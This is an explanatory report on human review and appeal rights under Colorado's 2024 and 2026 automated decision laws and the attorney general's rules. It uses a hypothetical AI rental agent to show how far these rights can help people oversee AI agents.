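# Human review and appeal rights in US state automated decision laws, and what they can do about AI agents

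## Background: automated decisions, human review and AI agents

A right to human review lets a person ask for a human to reconsider a decision that a machine made or shaped. Several US states now grant some form of this right in areas such as housing, employment and credit. The most developed versions are in Colorado, which passed a new law in May 2026, and California, where the state's privacy regulator wrote detailed regulations. Both states call the systems they regulate automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Businesses must comply with both sets of rules from 1 January 2027, which *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the real start of the compliance era for such systems.

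Companies have meanwhile begun to give whole tasks to AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as sending messages, moving money or changing records, without approval for each step. A right to review becomes useful only after a decision that a person wants to challenge, and by then an agent may have taken several further steps. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much such a right can help people oversee AI agents.

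### A rental application

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to fill vacant flats. An applicant uploads her form and a pay slip from each of her two jobs. The agent counts only one of the pay slips, calculates that her income is below the landlord's minimum, rejects her application and emails her the result. Then it offers the flat to the next person on the list, who accepts. All this takes a few minutes, and nobody in the landlord's office has looked at any of it.

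A human could have acted at three points: before the agent's actions, during them or after them.

Before-the-fact controls let someone approve an action or set a limit on it before it takes effect. The agent might draft the rejection and wait for an employee to confirm it, or the landlord might bar the agent from rejecting anyone. These controls take up staff time, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that humans cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, with closer control where an action is risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. Approval at a badly chosen point achieves little. In an example from *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, a user approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level detail.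 Similarly, an employee who had approved the plan "check applicants against our criteria and fill the flat" would not have seen the pay slips.

Someone can watch the agent while it works and stop it. In the rental case, the employee would have to spot the mistake in the few minutes before the next applicant accepts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that effective oversight is difficult when agents operate at superhuman speed and scale, and more difficult when several agents interact.

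After-the-fact review takes place once the agent has acted. The landlord might do it unprompted, for instance by checking a batch of last week's rejections, or the applicant might ask for it. State review rights give the applicant the power to start it. Its weakness is that the flat has already gone. However, the applicant knows that she sent two pay slips, which an employee at an approval screen probably does not know.

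She also has no access to the other controls, which serve whoever runs the agent, in this case the landlord. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20, a live "watch mode" in five, and a request for approval before high-risk steps such as payments in four browser agents. For affected people who did not delegate the task, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for notice, a way to contest the result and an institution accountable for it.

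### The parts of a review right

"Human review" can mean a full reconsideration by a senior employee or a glance at a screen. Dividing each legal right to human review into seven parts makes it possible to compare one right with another.

| Part | Question | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event gives a person the right? | The rejection, or perhaps only a rejection that no human took part in |
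| Notice | What must the organisation tell the person, and when? | That an automated system took part, why she was rejected and how to object |
| Request | Who has to ask, how, and by what deadline? | The applicant, perhaps through a web form within a set number of days |
| Reviewer | Who looks again, and with what training and authority? | An employee who can overrule the agent |
| Standard of review | What must the reviewer examine, and how independently? | Both pay slips afresh, or only the agent's summary of them |
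| Remedy | What must the organisation do if the decision was wrong? | Offer this flat, offer another one, or merely correct the record |
| Enforcement | Who can act if the organisation ignores its duties? | An attorney general, a regulator, or the applicant in court |

A failure in one part can make the others worthless. If the rejection email gives no reason, the applicant has no cause to mention her second job, and even a careful reviewer may repeat the agent's mistake. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made this point to Colorado's rulemakers in October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argued that a person must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it, and that an invitation to appeal is not enough by itself.

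Even an excellent human reviewer can be unable to remedy an agent's mistake. An employee may agree within an hour that the agent was wrong about a rental applicant, but by then the landlord has promised the flat to someone else, who also did nothing wrong, and the applicant may still have no home to rent.

### Where the idea came from

The oldest source of review rights in the United States is due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures when it takes away a person's liberty or property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before cutting off a person's welfare payments, with notice of the reasons, a chance to answer them in person and an impartial decision-maker. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed the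 person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra procedure against the burden on the government. Courts were thus debating when review should happen before these decisions were automated. Due process binds only government, so it does not protect someone whom a private landlord turns away.

The notice requirement comes from federal credit law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers landlords and employers. A landlord who rejects someone because of a report from a credit bureau or tenant-screening company must tell her so, name the company, and tell her that she has a right to a free copy and to dispute errors. The notices under both Acts are called adverse action notices. Disputes about a report go to the company that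 compiled it, and neither Act requires the lender or landlord to have a human reconsider the refusal.

The idea of a right to human review of automated decisions comes from Europe. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can try to avoid it by placing a human somewhere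 in the process, and European courts have had to decide cases on this issue.

### What AI agents do, and how they differ from scoring tools

Definitions of an agent differ slightly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features: the system breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external software, carries out intermediate steps without approval of each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan in response to results. Staufer and colleagues set a stricter test for their index by also requiring agents to be useful for general purposes. A product that only processed rental applications would fail that test but meet the definition given at the start, though the software's versatility makes no difference to the applicant.

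Nannini and colleagues describe hiring agents that work much like the rental example. Such an agent screens CVs against the job requirements, ranks the candidates, conducts a first screening by chat, schedules interviews and drafts emails rejecting or advancing candidates. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR among the rules relevant to this work. They also describe customer service agents, which look up a person's order history, process refunds and change orders, and finance agents, which extract data from invoices, check them against purchase orders and trigger payments. Finance agents fall into a stricter legal category in the EU if they assess creditworthiness. These are typical uses, and Nannini and colleagues don't measure how common each one is.

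There is better evidence on how closely people supervise the products. Eleven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are marketed for automating business work in areas such as human resources, sales and customer support. On six of the business platforms, an event such as a new email can trigger a deployed agent, which then completes its task without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval of actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it. Businesses may also get agents without seeking them out. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that OpenAI switched on its Dots agents by default for business customers on 1 December 2026.

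The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO concluded that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. This finding covers recruitment software in general, not only AI agents. UK law gives people the right to contest important automated decisions and to ask for a human to intervene, as the ICO explains in its report on agentic AI. Employers who do not know that they make such decisions are unlikely to tell anyone about that right.

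A scoring tool produces one output. A tenant-screening company's software, for example, gives the landlord a score between 0 and 100 and does nothing more. An employee then rejects the applicant based on the score, or the landlord applies a cut-off fixed in advance. A reviewer who wants to reconsider the rejection can start by setting the score aside, then read the file and decide for herself.

The rental agent works in small steps. It opens the files, picks out the documents that prove income, adds up the amounts, compares the total with the minimum, changes the status of the application, writes an email, sends it, selects the next applicant and makes an offer. The error occurs when the agent picks out the documents. This step looks like clerical work, but the error determines the outcome before the agent does anything recognisable as making a decision about a person.

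A person reviewing an agent's work has to find the faulty step, so she needs a record of what the agent did. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions, with the agent's reasoning visible, in only 10 of 30 products, while 12 either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users once they had reached a usage limit. The reviewer also has more to undo. Changing "rejected" back to "pending" is easy, but withdrawing an offer that another person has accepted may be impossible or unlawful. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that rollback, the usual way to restore a computer system to an earlier state, may fail for consequential and irreversible actions.

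An agent's chain of steps does let the landlord choose where to add oversight. Because the rejection, the email and the offer are separate actions, the landlord could require approval for the offer alone, or have the agent hold the flat for two days after each rejection. The landlord can't build these checks into a scoring tool, because everything after the score happens outside it.

### Timeline of the Colorado and California rules

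- **27 November 2023:** The California Privacy Protection Agency publishes a first draft of its ADMT regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Administrative Law adopted regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act*.
- **May 2024:** Colorado enacts Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act.
- **24 July 2025:** The California agency's board votes unanimously to finalise the regulations, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *CPPA Board Approves New Rules on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* records.
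- **August 2025:** Colorado's legislature postpones the AI Act. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* gives the new start date as 30 June 2026.
- **23 September 2025:** California's Office of Administrative Law has approved the regulations, the agency announces in California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They take effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have a further year to meet the ADMT requirements.
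- **27 April 2026:** A federal magistrate judge pauses enforcement of the Colorado AI Act in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) extends to any replacement that the legislature enacts in the same session. It protects companies until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
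- **14 May 2026:** Governor Jared Polis signs Senate Bill 26-189, the Colorado ADMT Act. It repeals and replaces the AI Act, which never took effect; the official record is Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).
- **11 August 2026:** Colorado's attorney general files draft rules under the new Act and invites comments until 26 October, according to Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.
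- **19 November 2026:** The attorney general adopts the rules, by Staney's account. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) also reports the adoption, on 2 December. Staney, writing a day later, adds that the rules are not yet final and that the court's pause on enforcement still holds.
- **1 January 2027:** The duties of the Colorado ADMT Act and California's ADMT requirements both begin.

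## Colorado: the 2024 appeal right and the 2026 law that replaced it

Colorado's legislature has written a right to human review twice. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 combined a right to appeal with duties to manage AI systems as a whole. The Colorado ADMT Act of 2026 drops most of those duties but keeps an individual right to human review, and it gives more detail about what the human reviewer must do.

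### The appeal right of 2024

The 2024 Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. Section 6-1-1703 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists what a deployer owed a person when such a decision went against her:

- a statement of the principal reasons, including how and how far the system contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from;
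- an opportunity to correct any incorrect personal data that the system had processed;
- an opportunity to appeal, which had to allow for human review "if technically feasible".

The feasibility condition applied only to the human review, so a deployer that could not technically provide a human reviewer would still have had to offer some kind of appeal, perhaps a second automated check. But human review would rarely have been technically infeasible. An employee can read two pay slips whatever software the landlord uses, and the Act made no allowance for the cost of her time.

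The only exception was that a deployer did not have to offer an appeal if doing so was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay might put their life or safety at risk. The Act did not specify who would judge this, so the deployer would presumably have judged first. The exception makes sense for urgent medical care, where waiting for an appeal could harm the patient. It has little bearing on a rejected rental application, because the Act did not require a landlord to suspend the rejection or hold the apartment during the appeal.

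The Act also did not require the reviewer to have training or the power to overrule the system, and it set no deadline for the review. The attorney general could have added some of these requirements by rule, but the legislature replaced the Act first.

Nobody ever used this appeal right, because the 2024 Act never took effect in practice.

### Delay, working group and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 with reservations. The National Law Review reports that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, originally due on 1 February 2026. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the legislature deadlocked repeatedly, and Polis convened a working group in autumn 2025 to find a compromise. By then lawmakers had postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

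The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's (2026) framework already contained the term "adverse outcome" and a list of excluded activities much like the one now in force. The legislature quickly adopted the framework largely intact. According to the Colorado General Assembly's record of the bill, sponsors introduced it on 1 May 2026, and by 9 May the Senate had passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

Section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) brings the replacement text into force on 1 January 2027, six months after the postponed start date of the 2024 Act. Read literally, this leaves the 2024 duties in effect for the second half of 2026. This made no practical difference because a court order had already barred the attorney general from enforcing them, and nobody else had the power to.

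### The duties that disappeared

Most of the 2024 Act concerned systems rather than individual decisions. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, disability, race or sex. Deployers also had to:

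- run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- complete an impact assessment for each system at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification;
- check every year that no system was causing algorithmic discrimination;
- publish a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed the risks;
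- tell the attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had discriminated.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees still had to offer appeals, but they were exempt from the programme, the assessments, the yearly check and the public summary if they met further conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

The 2026 Act does not require reasonable care, risk management programmes or impact assessments, which Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists among the most controversial elements of the old law. Developers must still give deployers documentation on a system's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years.

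The change matters most for errors that repeat. Suppose the rental agent overlooks the second pay slip of every applicant who has two jobs. Under the 2024 Act, a large landlord would have had to write an impact assessment covering the agent's known limitations, any metrics used to evaluate it and how it was monitored after deployment. Whoever wrote it might have noticed the pattern before any applicant complained. They could also have missed it, because the Act's core duty concerned discrimination and people with two jobs are not a protected group. The error would have counted as algorithmic discrimination only if it unlawfully disadvantaged, say, one sex or ethnic group.

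Under the 2026 Act, no human has to look at the agent's work until a rejected applicant asks for a review. If the reviewer finds the missing pay slip, the landlord must reconsider that one decision. The Act does not require the landlord to reopen similar rejections or repair the agent. Individual review therefore has to correct single errors and also be the main way to find faults in the system, although it covers only the decisions that people challenge.

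Other laws still give deployers reasons to check their systems. A landlord remains liable under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and compliance with the ADMT Act is no defence. In a discrimination case, courts must divide fault between deployer and developer according to their relative responsibility. The ADMT Act also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

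### The 2026 right, step by step

Section 6-1-1705 of the new Act gives rights to a person who experiences an adverse outcome from a consequential decision that a covered ADMT materially influenced. Adverse outcomes include refusals, terminations and material reductions. They also include materially worse prices or terms than similar people receive, if those prices or terms are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A landlord who accepts an applicant but demands an unusually large deposit could owe her a review.

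The 2026 law requires a closer link between the system and the decision than the 2024 Act, under which it was enough that the system's output assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The output must now be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must actually affect the outcome. A landlord could argue that an employee would have rejected the applicant anyway, and the applicant will seldom have the evidence to rebut this.

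The new right also covers more people. The 2024 Act protected only Colorado residents, but the 2026 Act also protects anyone whom a person doing business in Colorado is evaluating for access to an opportunity there, such as someone in Texas who applies for an apartment in Denver.

The applicant should learn of her rights from two notices. Before using the system, the landlord must disclose that the system plays a part in such decisions. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. Within 30 days after an adverse outcome, the landlord must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain her rights, and provide a simple way to request more information. That information includes the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied these details.

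The 2024 Act required disclosure of the "principal reason or reasons" for a decision, but the text of the 2026 Act does not. An applicant might learn that software assessed her income without learning that it rated her income too low. This weakens the review right, for the reason Kerry Thornhill gave the rulemakers. Federal law still entitles credit applicants to the lender's reasons.

After an adverse outcome, the applicant can request two things.

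#### Correction of data

The deployer must tell the person affected how to obtain her personal data and correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" that went into the decision. This right covers employees and job applicants, whom Colorado's general privacy law mostly leaves out. It does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. If a screening company has recorded an eviction that never happened, the applicant can have the record corrected but cannot demand a different score.

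The pay-slip error does not clearly fit any of these categories. The applicant could argue that the agent's total for her income is inaccurate personal data. The landlord could reply that both pay slips are on file and both are accurate. Correction works best when a wrong fact went into the system, and it may not help when the agent made a mistake with the right facts. To fix that kind of mistake, she needs a human to reconsider the decision.

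#### Human review

The deployer must provide "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that the 2026 Act does not define this phrase. The phrase lets deployers cite the cost of review as a reason to limit it, which the 2024 Act did not allow.

Both sides could make a reasonable case about how much human review a business using an AI agent must offer. The business might automate a million decisions cheaply, then find that reviewing even a small share takes more staff than it has. On the other hand, it owes reviews only to people who ask, and it has saved labour on the original decisions. The words "to the extent" also suggest that a deployer should offer whatever review it can afford rather than none. The Act requires the attorney general to clarify the section by rule.

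The reviewer must be an individual whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The definition of meaningful human review then sets four requirements:

1. **The reviewer considers relevant, available primary evidence.** In the rental case this means the pay slips themselves, and a summary written by the agent would not be enough.
2. **The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.** The Act does not specify how much or what kind.
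3. **The reviewer does not default to the system's output.** An employee who confirms every rejection because the agent is usually right would fail this test.
4. **The reviewer has access to enough information to understand the output.** This covers its intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it, but not source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

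The fourth requirement depends partly on the developer, which must supply instructions for human review where applicable. But a developer owes this documentation only if it marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise provided the system for use in consequential decisions. A landlord who adapts a general-purpose agent to screen tenants may receive no such documentation, and would have to work out the agent's limitations alone.

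The definition does not require the reviewer to be independent of the first decision. The employee who set up the rental agent or approved its rejections could also review them. The statute also sets no deadline for the review and no remedy if the reviewer disagrees with the agent. "Reconsideration" implies that the deployer will change a wrong decision if it can, but the Act does not require the deployer to offer another flat.

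| | Colorado AI Act (2024) | Colorado ADMT Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Never took effect in practice | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| Role of the system | Makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it | Materially influences the decision |
| Trigger | Adverse consequential decision | Adverse outcome, including some materially worse terms |
| Notice afterwards | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, type and sources of data | Description of the decision and the system's role within 30 days; further details on request |
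| Correction | Any incorrect personal data the system processed | Factually incorrect or materially inaccurate data; not opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations |
| Condition on human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Exception for best interest | Yes, for example if delay endangers life or safety | None |
| Reviewer and standard | No definition | Trained person with authority to override, who weighs primary evidence, does not default to the output and has enough information to understand it |
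| Remedy | Not specified | Reconsideration; result not specified |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with a 60-day cure period until 2030 |

### Who falls outside the right

The Act covers seven fields: education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Its exemptions exclude much of two of those fields from coverage.

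The review right does not apply to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to services their business associates provide to them. Covered entities include health insurers and most hospitals and doctors. A health-care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado, and employment decisions remain covered. Exempt organisations must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If they use a covered ADMT to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, they must also explain how to request human review "where applicable". The Act also exempts medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with FDA-supervised research and development by drug and device makers.

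Insurers count as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado statute on algorithms and external consumer data, which prohibits unfair discrimination. The exemption does not cover an insurer's decisions about its own staff or job applicants.

Schools and universities subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, can use their existing procedures for records, complaints and appeals, but they must offer a reasonable way to request correction and, where it applies, reconsideration. Lenders may combine the state notice with the adverse action notice that federal law already requires, but a rejected borrower can still ask for human review. The 2024 Act would have exempted banks whose regulators examined them under equivalent AI guidance, but the new Act has no such exemption.

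In employment, the Act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it defines "employer" and "employee" as Colorado's wage law does. A warehouse worker dismissed by a system can ask for a review, but a delivery driver who works as an independent contractor probably cannot, even if an agent closes her account and ends her income. The Act also excludes certain technologies and routine activities, which affects how far it applies to AI agents.

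### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the ADMT Act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, but the ADMT Act creates no new private right of action. An applicant whose landlord ignores her request for human review can complain to the attorney general, but she cannot sue the landlord for failing to provide it. She keeps any claims she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

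If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the office must send a notice and wait 60 days before bringing a case. A landlord could use that time to carry out the review that should have been offered at first. The attorney general can skip the wait for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on cases filed and cure periods offered, which will give the first official figures on enforcement.

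For the 2026–27 budget year, the legislature gave his department only $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The department has also said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement neither defines such violations nor binds the department later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties under them. Under the department's policy, a single mishandled request for review is unlikely to be a priority.

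### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the provisions on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to rework their models' outputs to match viewpoints the state preferred. It relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade with other states.

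The US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate argued that the Act threatened national and economic security by promoting "ideological bias".

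On the same day, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case. Weiser said in the joint motion that he did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act or any replacement until he had finished making rules, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. The magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. The pause therefore rests on an agreement between the parties, and the court has not found either Act unconstitutional.

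The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) forbids Weiser even to open an investigation. The order covers any violation that occurs during the pause, so a deployer that ignores a request for review during the pause is also protected from later enforcement, unless the court changes the order. xAI must file its request for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the "final adoption" of the rules. If the adoption on 19 November counts, the deadline is 17 December 2026. Staney wrote on 3 December that the pause still held but the rules were not yet final, which would make the deadline later.

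xAI may have to change its case, and the order allows it to amend its complaint. The duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it attacked in April, are absent from the 2026 Act. A challenge to the notices or to human review would need different arguments.

Unless the court rules by mid-December, the review right will take effect on 1 January 2027 with nobody able to enforce it, because the order restrains the attorney general and the Act lets nobody else bring a case.

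## Colorado's rules on what a human review must be

The Colorado ADMT Act requires a trained reviewer who can overrule the system. It does not specify whether that person may also have made the original decision, how long the review may take, or when a deployer may refuse a review as commercially unreasonable. The legislature left such questions to the attorney general, who had to adopt rules before 1 January 2027. Those rules, numbered 4 CCR 904-6, exist in three versions.

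The first draft appeared on 11 August 2026 in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). An interim draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general adopted the final text on 19 November. Staney quotes or reports the adopted text on three matters: the presumption that a system influenced a decision, the deadlines, and the ban on AI assistance during a review. The August draft gives much more detail on who may review, what they must examine and when a deployer may refuse, but the department may have changed any of those provisions before adoption.

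The adopted rules may not bind anyone yet. Staney wrote on 3 December that they were not final, but did not say what step remained. It may be publication in the state register, since under Colorado's Administrative Procedure Act a rule normally takes effect at least 20 days after publication there. Even after the rules take effect, the attorney general cannot enforce them until the order in the xAI case expires.

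### Six weeks to prepare

The American Financial Services Association, or AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have too little time to prepare, with two months or less between the final text and the start date. It argued that a review function needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a way to track and document cases. The rules were adopted 43 days before the 1 January start date.

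The Colorado Attorney General had promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October. That left 20 days for comments before the public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, credited the interim draft with constructive revisions but objected that the Attorney General's department had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost. The Chamber's first preference was a twelve-month delay. As a fallback, it proposed phasing in the duties, starting with those of highest impact, and gave human review as its example, so human review would still have been among the first duties to take effect.

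The Chamber also worried that businesses could lose the 60-day cure period over small mistakes. It wanted the "knowing" or "repeated" violations that forfeit the period to include only systemic or uncorrected failures. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, on the day of the hearing, groups from technology, banking and other industries raised similar concerns about timing and also pointed to possible conflicts with existing laws. The interim draft kept the January date, and the department's cover letter offered businesses only its statement about restrained enforcement.

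Consumer groups, by contrast, urged stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, also testified at the hearing.

### When a deployer has to prove that a human decided

A person can demand a review only if the system materially influenced the decision. In August the department asked the public to help it choose between two tests for this, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. By October it had settled on a presumption, and Rule 6.2 of the adopted text contains one.

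The presumption applies when the system produces an output about a person, such as a rank, score, classification or recommendation, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision-making process. As Staney puts it, if a recruiter saw the score, the state assumes that the score mattered.

The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the human decided. The adopted rules list several kinds:

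- the person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- she had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- she had the authority to conduct her own review;
- she had expertise in the subject;
- the deployer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

Staney does not report whether a deployer needs all of these. The last can hardly be required, because a deployer that agreed with its system could then never rebut the presumption.

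In Rule 6.3's hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. If she instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, she has no such evidence.

This presumption shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Many requests would otherwise fail because the employer holds any records of how it decided. If an employer has no records, its decision is presumed to be covered, and it owes the applicant a disclosure and an opportunity for review.

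In its comments on the August proposal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that correlation between an output and a decision does not establish causation. The Act requires the output to affect the outcome, and someone can look at a score without acting on it. The Chamber asked the department to narrow the rebuttal procedure in "Standard 2", one of the two tests, and to identify objective signs that a human had stayed meaningfully involved. As signs, it suggested authority to review relevant information, consider additional factors, and approve, modify or reject a recommendation. In October, Crenshaw again asked for a presumption no wider than the statute.

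The department kept the presumption and supplied a list of objective signs. The Chamber's suggestions mostly concern what a decision-maker is allowed to do, but the adopted list also covers what she did and how much time she had. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips on the result: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

As the Chamber says, seeing a score does not prove that it had an effect. But only the deployer can show what else the decision-maker considered, and the presumption does not hurt a deployer that has kept this evidence. Many employers have not kept it. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, writes that companies tracked how fast recruiters worked but never how they decided. They bought ranking software to get through candidates faster, and a recruiter who spends seconds on each candidate will struggle to show that she had time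 for an independent review.

If the rebuttal succeeds, the system is treated as not having materially influenced the decision, and the deployer owes the person affected neither the disclosure nor the review. There is a case for this, since a human has already weighed the evidence. But the deployer is the first to judge whether its own evidence for the rebuttal is good enough, and an applicant who receives no disclosure may never learn that there was anything to challenge. Only the attorney general could test the deployer's claim.

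The presumption is also unnecessary when no human reviews the agent's output before the decision. If the rental agent rejects an applicant by itself, the second condition fails, but the landlord gains nothing because the agent's output was the decision and meets the Act's own test directly. The same reasoning applies to software that filters people out before a human sees them. In an example in the August draft, an employer's system picks 10 of 87 candidates for interview, and the other 77 receive notices of an adverse outcome.

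### What the rejected person learns

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft restored the duty to give reasons, which the 2026 Act had dropped. A deployer would have to state specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment," and could not just refer to its internal standards or policies.

The draft adds further duties for particular kinds of reason:

- **Inferences.** The deployer identifies each inference and the personal data behind it.
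- **Scores.** It discloses the score itself. In the draft's example, a tenant who must pay double the usual deposit learns that software rated her risk of property damage at 82 out of 100.
- **Automatic denials.** It names the fact that led to rejection under its standards, such as a credit score of 580.
- **Missing information.** It states what was missing, but need not accept new material until the person asks for human review.

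A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be in breach. This would matter a great deal for deployers that do not understand how their systems work, because they could no longer lawfully answer that the software made the decision.

Suppose the landlord notifies the applicant that she was automatically denied because her income was below the minimum. She knows she earns enough, so she asks for the personal data used in the decision. Under the August draft, she would receive all the inputs about her and any scores, predictions or other inferences. She would see that the agent's figure for her income matched one pay slip, and she could point to the error in her request for review.

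The adopted rules may not give her this much. Staney reports only that the disclosure explains the role the tool played. On 24 October, after the interim draft, Thornhill filed the comment that Contestability later published. The comment still asked the department for reasons specific to the decision, so that people would receive grounds for a challenge and not just categories of data.

The August draft requires a deployer to name every data source, including the original source behind a data broker. Financial firms objected to this level of detail. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, SIFMA (2026), wanted permission to disclose sources by category where a firm cannot feasibly trace each item. A category such as "tenant-screening data" would be of little use to someone with a false eviction on file, because she needs to know which company to contact. The source's name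 matters much less to the applicant with two pay slips, who supplied the documents herself.

### The deadlines

The adopted rules set four periods. Three match the August draft, which also specifies when each one begins.

| What the deployer must do | Period begins with | August draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the disclosure | The decision | 30 days | 30 days |
| Provide further information about the system | Receipt of the person's request | At once by web link or phone; ten business days by post or email | 15 days |
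| Confirm a request for human review | Receipt of the request | 10 days | 10 days |
| Complete the review and reply | Receipt of the request | 45 days | 45 days |

The adopted limit of 15 days is close to the old limit for requests by post or email, which was ten business days, or usually two weeks. The larger question is whether a deployer must still answer immediately when someone follows a link. Under the August draft, the deployer could simply put the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data, on a web page.

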